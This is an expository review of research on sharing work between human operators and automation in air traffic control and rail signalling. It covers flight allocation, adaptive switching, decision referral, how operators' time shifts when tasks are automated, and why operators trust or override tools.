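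Dividing flights at random between the controller and the machine would create many mixed conflicts, in which each handles one of the two aircraft. Thirty aircraft form 435 pairs, and if the controller and the machine take 15 aircraft each, 15 × 15 = 225 of those pairs are mixed. Most pairs will never come near each other, but on average a random division would also split about half of those that do. Assigning interacting flights to the same side avoids this, but works less well in dense traffic. If flight A interacts with B, and B with C, all three have to go to the same side, and in dense traffic such a chain might include most of the sector's flights.

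In the Delft experiments, the controller always resolved the mixed conflicts that remained, because the software had no information about the controller's plans. The drawback is that the controller has probably been paying little attention to one of the two aircraft. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* favours letting the machine resolve mixed conflicts too, but warns that controller and machine might keep reacting to each other. For example, if two aircraft are at the same altitude and each side climbs its own by 1,000 feet, they are still in conflict.

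One possible way to divide tasks comes from flight-centric control, a concept in which each human controller handles particular flights instead of a sector. When two controllers' flights are in conflict, an algorithm calculates which flight would need the smaller deviation to resolve it, and that flight's controller must act. The same method could assign the conflict to either a controller or a machine if it also accounted for what the machine can do.

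### Which flights to give the machine

To keep interacting flights together, a system has to predict which flights will interact. For the thesis, de Rooij showed controllers snapshots of real traffic, each with one extra flight added. The controllers marked the aircraft that were relevant to the added flight and rated how complex that flight would be to handle.

The controllers largely agreed about which aircraft mattered, but they did not all use the same criteria. Some left out a conflicting aircraft if the solution was obvious, while others included aircraft that were not in conflict but limited the possible solutions. Their complexity ratings varied, but they broadly agreed about which flights were very simple or very complex. Flights with more marked aircraft tended to get higher complexity ratings, although the correlation was only moderate. A machine learning model could predict the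 ratings to some extent, but it would need to improve before a control room could use it to allocate flights.

To start with, it may be enough for controllers to agree on which flights are clearly simple and which are clearly complex. The thesis proposes giving the machine only the clearly simple flights and leaving the complex and doubtful ones to the controller, because handling an easy flight by hand is a small nuisance compared with the machine being given a difficult one. A model tuned to each controller might be more accurate, but flights could then move between the controller and the machine whenever a colleague took over the desk.

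The study used only one traffic snapshot for each sector. It also could not establish which flights count as "simple", because a technical fault lost most of the controllers' answers about whether they would delegate each flight.

### A test of two fixed allocations

In the thesis's final experiment, 14 controllers each worked the same 25 minutes of busy traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg twice, with a different allocation of flights each time. Both allocations were meant to give the machine about half the flights, and the controllers could not change them. The software could now send flights on direct routes and warn of mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead.

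The flow-based allocation gave the machine all flights that had to climb or descend by less than 5,000 feet, along with Amsterdam's arrivals and departures. The interaction-based allocation was based on a simulation of the traffic without intervention. If two flights came within 10 nautical miles of each other (twice the required horizontal distance) at similar altitudes, both were meant to go to the controller or both to the machine.

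| Result | Flow-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers | 8 | 0 |
| Altitude instructions per controller, first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked the allocation a great deal | 5 | 0 |
| Controllers who preferred it to the other | 2 | 9 |

Controllers used a tool to check the future distance between about 18 pairs of aircraft in each run. Significantly fewer of these pairs were mixed under the interaction-based allocation, as its designers intended.

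The difference in alerts is less informative. It arose mainly because the software descended Amsterdam arrivals too late, so they met a westbound flight under human control. Existing agreements between control centres require those arrivals to be lower by that point, but the software did not include these agreements. Adding that rule might have prevented most of the alerts without changing the allocation.

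Workload was significantly lower under the interaction-based allocation only in the last five minutes. By then, controllers were handling 46 per cent of the flights under that allocation and 63 per cent under the flow-based one, which could explain the difference by itself. The total distance flown did not differ significantly. Of 294 flights under human control in both runs, 36 had a noticeably shorter route with the interaction-based allocation and 15 with the flow-based one. The rest had routes of about the same length.

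When the controllers could not take a flight back from the machine, they said they wanted to be able to prompt it, for example to start a planned descent early, instead of having to move their own aircraft out of the way. One strongly trusted how the machine handled its own flights but felt that it often did not take the controller's flights into account. Several considered the two allocations equally unsafe because, under both, the software gave some instructions that current rules would not allow.

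The thesis concludes that a controller and a machine can feasibly share an airspace if the machine handles only some of the flights, can give the same instructions as a controller, and follows the same agreements with neighbouring centres. It describes fully autonomous control as unlikely soon and suggests dividing the work both by flight and by function. Neither experiment had controllers work the same traffic without automation, so the experiments are better evidence about how to share traffic than about whether to share it.

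### Switching when workload rises

Adaptive allocation moves tasks to the machine when there is a sign of trouble. It is meant to help a controller who becomes overloaded halfway through a session, which a fixed allocation cannot do. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021), the trigger can be a critical event (such as a breakdown), a drop in performance, or a change in the operator's bodily signals.

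Rauffet also reports an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated swarm of drones searching for vehicles. A program estimated their workload in real time and turned on assistance at two levels. At high workload (level 4), it made unread messages and areas without drones flash on the screen. At overload (level 5), it analysed messages, marked possible targets on the map and sent drones to areas that had none.

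Participants with machine assistance spent significantly less time at high workload than people in an earlier experiment without it (t(45) = 2.22, p < 0.05). Time spent at overload did not differ significantly, although the machine took over the most work at that level.

One explanation is that the assistance created work as well as removing it. Participants detected significantly more vehicles and then had to deal with each one. Rauffet gives this as the reason average workload did not fall. Participants also processed messages better, so the assistance may have helped them do more with the same effort.

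The study has a weakness, because it compares two experiments rather than randomly formed groups. Rauffet describes the test as paired, but 24 people measured twice would give 23 degrees of freedom. The reported 45 degrees of freedom fits two separate groups with 47 people in total. The workload estimate also both triggered the assistance and measured its success. If the estimate depended partly on behaviour that the assistance changed, it could fall even if people were working just as hard.

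### Approval, veto and the time to object

Adaptive allocation also needs a rule about who can stop a task from being reassigned. CODA, an assistant designed by Veyrié and colleagues, takes over minor tasks from en route controllers, such as a routine change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, but leaves the controller to keep aircraft safely apart. In manual mode it only provides information. In "light" mode it recommends taking a task and waits for approval, and in "strong" mode it takes the task unless the controller vetoes it. The light and strong modes are much like levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

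If a controller does not respond to the notice, the task stays with them in light mode but passes to the machine in strong mode. Strong mode is for periods of high demand, when a controller is also most likely to miss the notice.

The original design allowed five seconds for a veto. Two experienced controllers who reviewed it said this was much too short, and ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the machine started it. They asked to see a change of mode about five minutes ahead, because it could affect their plans for the traffic.

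CODA decides when to switch by combining the present situation with a forecast:

S = w₁ × (current level) + w₂ × (predicted level)

Each level is 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, and the two weights add up to 1. The system calculates a score for traffic, another for the number of minor tasks and, if it has a reliable estimate, a third for the controller's mental state. It then uses the highest score.

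The threshold for giving the machine more tasks is higher than the threshold for returning to the previous mode. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the system enters light mode at a score of 2.5 and leaves it at 1.5 (the thresholds are invented). Medium traffic with a forecast of high traffic scores 2.5, so the system offers to take tasks. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2 and the system stays in light mode. With a single threshold at 2.5, a forecast that alternated between medium and high would keep switching the mode. The score also has to stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. The system cannot enter strong mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

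Eight experienced controllers took part in the design workshops and helped establish what controllers might accept. The workshops did not test whether CODA reduces workload.

### Referring cases to a person whose accuracy falls with load

A workload threshold determines when to relieve an operator, but not which tasks to move or how many. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, solve both problems for a simple kind of work. A machine examines a batch of yes-or-no cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a person, who becomes less accurate as the number of referrals rises.

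Suppose there are five cases, and the machine's chances of getting them wrong are 30, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The machine refers the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The person's error rate on each referred case is 2.5 per cent times the number referred, so it is 2.5 per cent for one case and 5 per cent each for two.

| Cases referred | Machine's expected errors | Person's expected errors | Total |
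|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 × 0.025 = 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 | 0.625 |

Two referrals give the fewest expected errors. Referring a third case to the person would prevent 0.025 expected errors on that case, because the person would get it wrong 7.5 per cent of the time and the machine 10 per cent. But it would also raise the person's error rate on the other two cases from 5 to 7.5 per cent each, adding 0.05 expected errors. A rule that referred every case on which the person would do better than the machine would therefore refer too many.

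The calculation does not include boredom. If two cases left the operator with too little to do, a control room could set a minimum of three, which would add 0.025 expected errors per batch. Kaza and colleagues let the designer exclude very low loads for this reason.

Their general version also covers mistakes that are not equally serious. Let p be the machine's estimate of the probability that the correct answer is yes. A miss (answering no when the answer is yes) costs c₁, and a false alarm costs c₂. If correct answers cost nothing, the machine's expected cost when it chooses the better answer is

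M(p) = the smaller of p × c₁ and (1 − p) × c₂

If the machine refers w cases, the person correctly identifies a share T(w) of the true yes cases and raises a false alarm on a share F(w) of the others. The expected cost of referring a case is

H(p, w) = c₀ + p × (1 − T(w)) × c₁ + (1 − p) × F(w) × c₂

where c₀ is the cost of the referral itself. The difference, R(p, w) = M(p) − H(p, w), is the referral index, which measures how much the referral is expected to save.

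For example, suppose that a miss carries a loss of 12, a false alarm 8 and a referral 0, and that at the present load the person identifies 80 per cent of yes cases and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of the others. If p is 0.3, the machine would answer no, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The person's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 12 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 8 = 1.28, so a referral reduces the expected loss by 2.32. If p is 0.05, the machine's expected loss is 0.6 and the person's is 0.88. The index is then −0.28, so a referral would increase the expected loss.

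For each possible load w, the algorithm picks the w cases with the highest indices and adds up those indices. It then chooses the load with the largest sum. This gives the lowest total expected cost, because that total equals the expected cost if the machine decided every case itself, which is fixed, minus the sum of the referred cases' indices.

Kaza and colleagues tested the method with a simulated radar screen on which people classified objects as hostile or not. One group worked with loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects in two minutes, which showed how accuracy changed with load. A second group received referrals chosen by the algorithm or at random. The random method always referred seven objects out of 30, while the algorithm referred a varying number, rarely more than nine. Among the 14 people with valid data, the algorithm's choices led to significantly lower costs than random ones (t(13)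 = 25.61).

Random referral is a weak baseline, however. In the researchers' computer simulations, a method that always referred the same number of cases but chose them by their indices did almost as well as the full algorithm. Most of the benefit in those simulations therefore came from referring the right cases rather than from adjusting the load to each batch. A steady load may also suit operators better, since the researchers cite evidence that variation can itself cause stress and fatigue.

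The measured effect of load may also be too small. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first group. Those 10 probably included the people who coped worst with the time pressure. A control room that relied on the remaining results could refer too many cases to its slower operators.

The method also works only if the machine accurately estimates its chance of error. If it estimates 1 per cent for a difficult case when the real chance is 30 per cent, the case will probably never reach a person. Another difficulty is that the mathematics treats cases as independent, while in traffic one case can affect another. In the five-case example, each of the two referred flights might conflict with one that the machine has kept. The person would then have to resolve both conflicts, and the 5 per cent error rate would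 no longer apply.

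## How operators' time shifts when routine tasks are automated

Software that takes over a routine task should free some of the operator's time. The most detailed measurements are of British signallers, who spent much less time on their controls under automatic route setting. They spent most of the time saved watching the screens and a little of it directing the software. In a Dutch simulation, some of the work moved to another desk.

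### Four outcomes

Suppose a tool takes over a task that used to take a signaller 200 seconds in every 15 minutes. A log of the signaller's actions would show less work, but the drop could have four explanations.

| Outcome | What happens to the 200 seconds | What an action log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | The signaller can rest or do something else | Less work |
| Time moved to monitoring | The signaller watches the software do the task | Less work |
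| Time moved to managing the tool | The signaller predicts, corrects or blocks what the software does | Less work, apart from the corrections |
| Work passed to a colleague | Someone at another desk does it | Less work at one desk, more at another |

One tool can have several of these effects. The signaller might spend 120 of the 200 seconds watching the software and 30 correcting it, which leaves 50 seconds free. If the tool also creates 60 seconds of work at the next desk, the control room as a whole has lost ten seconds:

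Net time saved = R − M − G − C = 200 − 120 − 30 − 60 = −10 seconds

R is the time the task used to take, M the extra time spent monitoring, G the time spent managing the tool, and C the extra time a colleague spends working. The sum measures time, not effort, so the signaller may still find the shift easier. Watching trains is usually less demanding than setting routes for them, and it is useful if it helps the signaller catch a mistake.

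### Six signallers at three levels of automation

Balfe and colleagues used a simulator to compare manual route setting, auto-routes and automatic route setting at a large London signal box. Six signallers took part, all men with at least five years' experience there. Staff shortages at the signal box prevented more from taking part.

Each signaller worked the same half-hour of the timetable three times, once at each level of automation, in an order that varied between signallers. The first 15 minutes were normal. The researchers then closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to route trains around it and manage the delays. They chose this disruption partly because it needed few telephone calls, as many calls could have masked the effect of the automation.

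Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 on a scale designed for signalling. The simulator also gave each run a percentage score for how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Average result | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload in normal running | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the platform closed | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
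| Performance over the whole half-hour | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Overall workload differed significantly between all three levels. The signallers even rated handling a closed platform with automatic route setting as less work than setting routes by hand during normal running.

But automatic route setting helped less after the platform closed, when the signallers needed it most. In normal running, it reduced the rating by 2.63 points compared with manual control, but by only 1.83 after the closure. Its advantage over auto-routes fell from 1.54 points to 0.68. Signallers who had been routing every train by hand kept doing so around the closed platform. Those with automatic route setting had to start routing trains themselves, and probably had to work out what was going on first. Researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps a lot when work is light and less, or not at all, when work is heavy.

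Signallers performed significantly worse under manual control than with auto-routes or automatic route setting, which did not differ significantly from each other. Two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Scores varied least under automatic route setting, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points compared with 5.0 for auto-routes and 4.0 for manual control. The simulator scored each half-hour as a whole, so it is unclear how much the automation improved performance during the disruption. The lower scores under manual control may also partly reflect the time it takes to set routes by hand rather than worse decisions.

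These results are more favourable than the group's earlier interviews and observations, which suggested that automation did not reduce workload during disruption. Both findings may be right, because the simulated disruption lasted only 15 minutes and involved a single closed platform and hardly any telephone calls. Real disruptions can last for hours while delays spread and drivers phone in.

### What the signallers did instead

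A researcher recorded the signallers' activity as they worked. Watching the screens counted as "active monitoring" if the signaller was sitting upright and "passive monitoring" if they were sitting back. Any use of the trackerball, which moves the on-screen pointer, counted as an intervention. The table gives the average for a 15-minute period, combining normal and disrupted running. The last row is the remaining time, most of which was active monitoring.

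| Activity | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the trackerball | 389 s (43%) | 185 s (21%) | 108 s (12%) |
| Passive monitoring | 22 s (2%) | 236 s (26%) | 365 s (41%) |
| Everything else | 490 s (54%) | 480 s (53%) | 427 s (47%) |

Compared with manual control, automatic route setting reduced signallers' trackerball use by 281 seconds and increased their passive monitoring by 344 seconds. On average, they spent all the time freed from the trackerball on monitoring, plus about a minute taken from other activities. Quiet time, when they did nothing connected with signalling, averaged less than 80 seconds at every level of automation.

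The simulator results may overstate the share of time signallers spend monitoring. The same researchers found that quiet time took up 22 per cent of signallers' time in live control rooms but less than 9 per cent in the simulator, perhaps because people are less inclined to make tea or read a newspaper when researchers are watching them for half an hour.

Posture is also a rough guide to attention, since a signaller sitting back may be planning the next ten minutes or thinking about something else. Still, the signallers hardly ever sat back and watched under manual control, even though they had a little quiet time. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers watch to keep track of changes the software makes, which they don't need to do when they make every change themselves.

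When the platform closed, passive monitoring under automatic route setting fell sharply, and active monitoring rose to about the same level as in the other conditions. The signallers had apparently been using passive monitoring, which is less demanding, as a reserve that they could give up when needed, unlike a telephone call. How much of it they did was partly a matter of choice, since the time varied widely (mean 365 seconds, standard deviation 273).

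Signallers also spent some time managing the software. They can place a "reminder" on a signal, which prevents both people and the automation from setting a route there. Reminders are mainly for safety, but signallers also use them to prevent the software from setting routes they disagree with. They spent an average of 14 seconds on reminders under automatic route setting and 2 seconds under manual control, although the closed platform needed protection in both cases. Time spent setting routes fell from 127 seconds to 16, so the extra time on reminders offset about a tenth of that saving.

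This probably underestimates the time operators spent dealing with the software, because thinking about what it would do next would have counted as monitoring. Route setting and reminders account for no more than a third of trackerball use under either manual control or automatic route setting, and it is unclear what the rest was for.

*Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) combines an experiment with interviews and observations of signallers at work. Balfe concludes that automatic route setting reduces workload and improves performance, even though it gives signallers poor feedback and few ways to control it. Better feedback might save more time, because signallers would have to guess less.

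Auto-routes, the simpler form of automation, achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction in trackerball use. During the disruption, trackerball use was similar at both levels of automation. A railway that mainly wants to reduce signallers' manual work may not need software that also decides the order of trains.

### The missing field studies

Automatic route setting does not learn, so the best evidence about machine learning tools would come from measuring how control room operators spend their time before and after such a tool is introduced. No published study appears to have done this.

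Infrabel would be a good place to study this shift, because its control rooms already log every action. But the forecasts by Sobrie and colleagues, the simulation in *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles*, and the work on train delays and automation use in *Explainable predictive analytics and decision support for real-time control room management* don't show which tasks grew or shrank because of a new tool, or what operators prefer to do with the time it frees. A forecast that links automation with low workload isn't evidence that automation lowers workload.

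Developers also tend to have goals other than saving operators' time. LVNL, which provides air traffic control in the Netherlands, has a machine learning tool for supervisors and flow managers at its Amsterdam area control centre, and says the tool's ultimate goal is to reduce delays. The tool could do this whether it saved supervisors time or took up more of it. Outside transport, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports lower perceived workload among people using an AI recommendation system in simulated chemical plant control. This is encouraging, but a lower workload rating does not show how they spent their time.

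A before-and-after study would need a comparison group, because traffic, weather and timetables change too. For example, some Belgian desks could receive a tool that drafts the reasons for delays, while similar desks work without it.

| Logged seconds per 15 minutes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording delays, desks with the tool | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| Recording delays, other desks | 90 | 80 | −10 |
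| Adapting routes, desks with the tool | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Adapting routes, other desks | 60 | 65 | +5 |

The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the other desks from the change at the desks with the tool:

Effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

After the tool was introduced, the logged time spent recording delays fell by 50 seconds at desks with the tool and by 10 seconds at the comparison desks. The tool's effect is the difference between these changes, a reduction of 40 seconds. Time spent adapting routes rose by 15 seconds at desks with the tool and by 5 seconds at the comparison desks, so the tool's effect was an increase of 10 seconds.

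This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If managers gave the tool first to desks that had just had an unusually bad month, those desks would probably have become quieter anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include that change as an effect of the tool. Introducing the tool to desks in a random order would largely solve this.

The extra ten seconds spent adapting routes could also reflect what operators prefer. Adapting routes reduces delays, and operators have some choice about how often to do it, so they may have wanted to do more of it all along. However, a supervisor might have moved more trains to the desks with the tool, or operators might have felt pressure to look busy. The remaining 30 seconds would not appear in the log, so someone would have to observe or ask the operators to find out whether they spent that time monitoring,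 talking to a colleague or resting.

### Drivers do less and controllers do more

Automation in one job can also change the work in another. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) examined this for grade 2 trains in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail document D32.4).

A Swedish desk study examined the driver's tasks one by one. The software takes over accelerating, braking and stopping at stations. The driver stays in the cab to monitor it and takes over if there is a fault or the train enters an area where the software is not allowed to drive. The driver makes fewer decisions, but more of them concern rare and serious events. Of the four outcomes, this is almost entirely time moved to monitoring. The analysis is a prediction from current practice and earlier research, and nobody has yet checked it against grade 2 trains in service on the line studied.

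Research on how automation affects drivers' workload is inconsistent. *Mental workload assessment and prediction for train operators*, a review of studies of cab systems, suggests that results differ partly because researchers look at different stages of the task. For example, software that removes the effort of braking may give the driver more information to take in.

The Dutch part of the report, on control rooms, describes a simulation in which seven drivers, thirteen traffic controllers and six network controllers worked in teams on the line through Schiphol Airport. In the Netherlands, traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers. Network controllers oversee several traffic controllers' areas and reroute, replan or cancel trains.

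Each team worked two scenarios in the morning with ordinary trains and repeated them after lunch with grade 2 trains. In one scenario, several trains were 6 to 10 minutes late. In the other, the police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session.

| Average workload | Ordinary trains | Grade 2 trains |
|---|---|---|
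| Late trains: drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Late trains: traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Late trains: network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption: drivers | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Disruption: traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption: network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

For the two groups of controllers, the increase was statistically significant overall and in the scenario with late trains, but not in the disruption. Some groups were tiny, and only three drivers gave a rating for late trains at grade 2.

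The network controllers' extra work came from a change in how the railway handles delays. Currently, if a train is late, a Dutch traffic controller changes when the system will set its route but doesn't change the timetable. A grade 2 train sets its speed according to the timetable, so someone has to update it. In the simulation, the network controller did this. Traffic controllers no longer had to adjust route-setting times, but both groups said they had more actions to perform.

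This is a clear example of work passing to a colleague, and part of that work was new. If the researchers had measured only how often traffic controllers changed the time for setting a route, they would have recorded a reduction in work.

One reason to think the increase was real is that participants had already seen the afternoon scenarios and found them easier, which should have lowered the afternoon ratings. But they also had to use new displays after only a short training session, and the simulator had technical faults. None of the network controllers knew the area, and only five of the thirteen traffic controllers did.

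The increase may not last, because the system was at an early stage. It did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, so controllers had to do this without help. Dressler and colleagues conclude that either the software must fit Dutch roles and procedures better, or those roles and procedures must change. They do not consider the results mature enough to use in a business case. Technical problems also kept them from analysing performance logs, so it is unknown how many seconds longer or shorter each task took.

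Some of the work might eventually disappear. Drivers now sometimes call traffic controllers when they think they can make up lost time, and participants expected fewer such calls once software was doing the driving. But the observers saw no change in communication during the simulation.

### When software finds the conflict

Software can also save time on one task and make the next one slower. Air traffic controllers learn about the surrounding traffic while searching for conflicts, and they need that knowledge to resolve the conflicts. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues tested what happens when software does the searching.

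Eight retired controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, took part in the NASA simulation in May 2015. Each worked a high-altitude sector with a peak of either 18 aircraft, about the normal level, or 22. In one condition, they looked for conflicts themselves and pressed a key when they found one. In the other, the radar display hid all the aircraft until the software detected a conflict. It then showed all the traffic, highlighting the two aircraft involved, and the controller had to resolve the conflict.

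The researchers measured the time from detection to the controller's instruction. The table shows how often it was 30 seconds or less.

| Conflicts | Software searched | Controller searched |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 59% |
| With normal traffic | 46% | 56% |
| With 20% more traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

Controllers were quicker in every comparison when they had found the conflict themselves. This consistency is persuasive, although the study included only eight controllers and the paper reports no significance tests.

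The difference in response times is probably smaller than it looks. When controllers searched for traffic themselves, the clock started only when they pressed a key. If a controller studied two aircraft for 20 seconds first, that time was not counted, and some controllers may have forgotten to press the key straight away. When the software searched, the clock started as soon as the traffic appeared, and controllers sometimes had to separate overlapping labels before they could read them. The measure also leaves out search time, so the software may have saved time overall even if controllers took longer to respond.

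The controllers' strategy also changed. When they searched for conflicts themselves, they sometimes noticed one and waited, because a later instruction would fit better with their plans for other aircraft. When the software presented the conflict, they usually dealt with it at once, and seldom waited until fewer than 200 seconds remained before the aircraft would be too close. Mercer and colleagues call this "see and fix". Acting early leaves more margin for error, but controllers might turn an aircraft without considering what the next conflict will require.

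The researchers hid the traffic to isolate the effect of searching, and did not propose doing so in real control rooms. A controller who could see the aircraft between alerts would know more about them and might respond faster. But controllers who expect software to find every conflict may look less carefully, so some of the effect could remain with a normal display.

### One hour of a signaller's shift

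Automating routine tasks can make an hour's work much easier on average but leave the worst five minutes as hard as before. Suppose a signaller starts at eight o'clock, traffic is normal for 40 minutes, and then a set of points fails at a junction. The first five minutes after the failure are the most demanding, and the recovery takes the rest of the hour. All the figures are invented, and they count work that needs the signaller's full attention, including directing the software but not passive monitoring.

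| Part of the hour | Time available | Work under manual control | Work with automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 8:40, normal running | 2,400 s | 1,400 s | 520 s |
| 8:40 to 8:45, points failure | 300 s | 285 s | 290 s |
| 8:45 to 9:00, recovery | 900 s | 600 s | 450 s |
| Whole hour | 3,600 s | 2,285 s | 1,260 s |

Automatic route setting reduces the signaller's work over the hour by 1,025 seconds, or 45 per cent. The signaller is busy for 35 per cent of the hour instead of 63 per cent, and can use the time saved to watch the trains or rest. But for five minutes after the failure, the signaller is busy for 97 per cent of the time, slightly more than under manual control.

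| Work from 8:40 to 8:45 | Manual control | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to drivers and the repair team | 120 s | 120 s |
| Protecting the failed points | 30 s | 30 s |
| Deciding which trains go where | 90 s | 90 s |
| Setting routes | 45 s | 15 s |
| Catching up and directing the software | 0 s | 35 s |
| Total | 285 s | 290 s |

The software saves the signaller 30 seconds because it still sets routes for trains away from the junction. The signaller still has to talk to drivers and the repair team, and also spends 35 seconds working out where the trains are and stopping the software from sending them towards the failed points.

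This case is harsher than the London experiment, where automation still reduced workload after the platform closed. That disruption involved few calls, which take up the largest share of the time here. If catching up took 10 seconds instead of 35, automatic route setting would reduce the work in these five minutes too, but only by 20 seconds. The assistance in Rauffet's drone experiment likewise reduced the time operators spent at high workload but had no significant effect on the time they spent overloaded.

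A supervisor who saw only a 15-minute average would have no reason to think that the signaller with automatic route setting needed help. Between 8:30 and 8:45, this signaller has 130 seconds of work before the failure and 290 seconds after it, a total of 420 seconds out of 900, or 47 per cent.

The supervisor might decide that the signaller at this desk can handle more trains. If the extra trains add 25 seconds of work to the five minutes after the failure and 200 seconds to the rest of the hour, the signaller is busy for 41 per cent of the hour, still far less than under manual control. But the five minutes after the failure now contain 315 seconds of work, 15 more than the signaller has, so a driver has to wait for an answer or a decision goes unchecked.

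At that moment, passing work to a colleague would help more than automating more of the routine route setting. If someone at a quieter desk took all the calls and needed 20 seconds of the signaller's time to pass on what they had learned, the signaller's work would fall from 290 seconds to 190. Automating the last 15 seconds of route setting would reduce it only to 275. The colleague would need at least two minutes free, though, which is less likely if the control room has already used the time saved by automation to run with fewer people.

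## Why operators accept, override or switch off the tools

A tool saves time only if operators let it do some of the work, and their stated trust in it does not reliably predict whether they will. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires and interviews. Reliance is how far the tool's output determines what happens, so researchers have to observe it. Trust and reliance do not always match. For example, the Maastricht controllers who ignored suggestions about which flights to delegate still gave the software most of their traffic.

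### What makes operators rely on a tool

In laboratory studies, people generally use automation as far as they trust it, and their trust depends mostly on how well it performs. Balfe and colleagues point out that reliability has two meanings, because a system can run for years without breaking down and still make poor decisions. They cite a meta-analysis which found that automation less than 70 per cent reliable is worse than none.

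Operators do not necessarily abandon a tool that makes many mistakes. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a Delft thesis on air traffic controllers' acceptance of automated advice, cites a study by Wickens and colleagues of software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. A false alarm rate of 45 per cent had little effect on how controllers used the software, because they checked its warnings against the raw data.

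Checking takes time, which can make even an accurate tool unattractive. Suppose an operator needs m seconds to solve a problem unaided and c seconds to check the tool's advice, and a share r of the advice is good. If the operator solves the problem unaided whenever the advice is bad, the tool saves time on average when

c + (1 − r) × m < m, which is the same as c < r × m

If an operator can solve a problem in 40 seconds without the tool, and the tool's advice is right 90 per cent of the time, checking the advice saves time on average only when it takes less than 36 seconds. If checking takes 15 seconds, the operator spends an average of 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 19 seconds on the problem. If it takes 38 seconds, the average is 42, and the operator would do better to ignore the tool. This calculation assumes that checking catches every mistake. Accepting advice unchecked takes almost no time, so it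 is tempting when traffic is heavy.

A tool takes less effort to check when operators can predict what it will do. A signaller who knows which trains the route-setting software handles badly can concentrate on those and leave the rest to the software.

Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they use automation. According to research that Westin reviews, people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to work by hand when they trust themselves more. This balance can shift quickly. Balfe and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation once a fault made the plant too hard to run by hand.

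### What signallers say about route setting and what they do

Balfe and colleagues also used their observations of 21 British signallers to test whether trust explains how experienced operators use automation. They observed three sessions at each of eight desks in four signalling centres, always between 4.30 and 6 p.m., so that the sessions at a desk involved almost the same trains. Afterwards each signaller rated 19 statements about automatic route setting (ARS), such as "I understand how ARS works", on a five-point scale.

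The signallers behaved very differently in similar conditions. Individuals spent from 1 to 19 per cent of their time intervening, and from 16 to 73 per cent only monitoring. Balfe and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the individual rather than the desk. But the same person's behaviour could also vary. One signaller, whom they observed twice at the same desk on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

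On average the signallers neither trusted nor distrusted the software, though three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it coped well with disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but only one chose to work without it. The others apparently treated it as a limited aid, useful for the trains it could handle.

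To link these opinions with behaviour, the researchers compared each signaller's behaviour with that of others at the same desk. They classed eight signallers as low on intervention and five as high. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, could rely on it, and trusted it. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Signallers who monitored a lot gave much the same answers as those who monitored little.

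Balfe and colleagues conclude that, in real control rooms, operators' understanding of the software may matter more than its reliability or competence. For example, if a late freight train is approaching a junction and the signaller cannot tell whether the software will hold it, the cautious choice is to set the route by hand. A signaller who knows how the software ranks late trains can leave it alone, or step in only when the ranking will give a bad result.

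The study shows convincingly that signallers differ in how much they intervene, but not why. Everyone agreed that the software was competent in normal running, so views of its competence can hardly explain the difference, though they may be why nearly all signallers kept it switched on. The researchers also relied on signallers' own ratings of their understanding and did not test whether they could predict the next route. Low interveners agreed more that the software gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not display the route it is about to set. Some of their answers may therefore express general goodwill towards the system.

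A few of the results could also be due to chance. Comparing nineteen statements across three kinds of behaviour takes 57 tests, and about three of those would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if trust had no effect. Nine were significant, so there is probably a real link, but it is unclear which came first. A signaller who intervenes often may understand the software poorly, or may have seen more of its mistakes.

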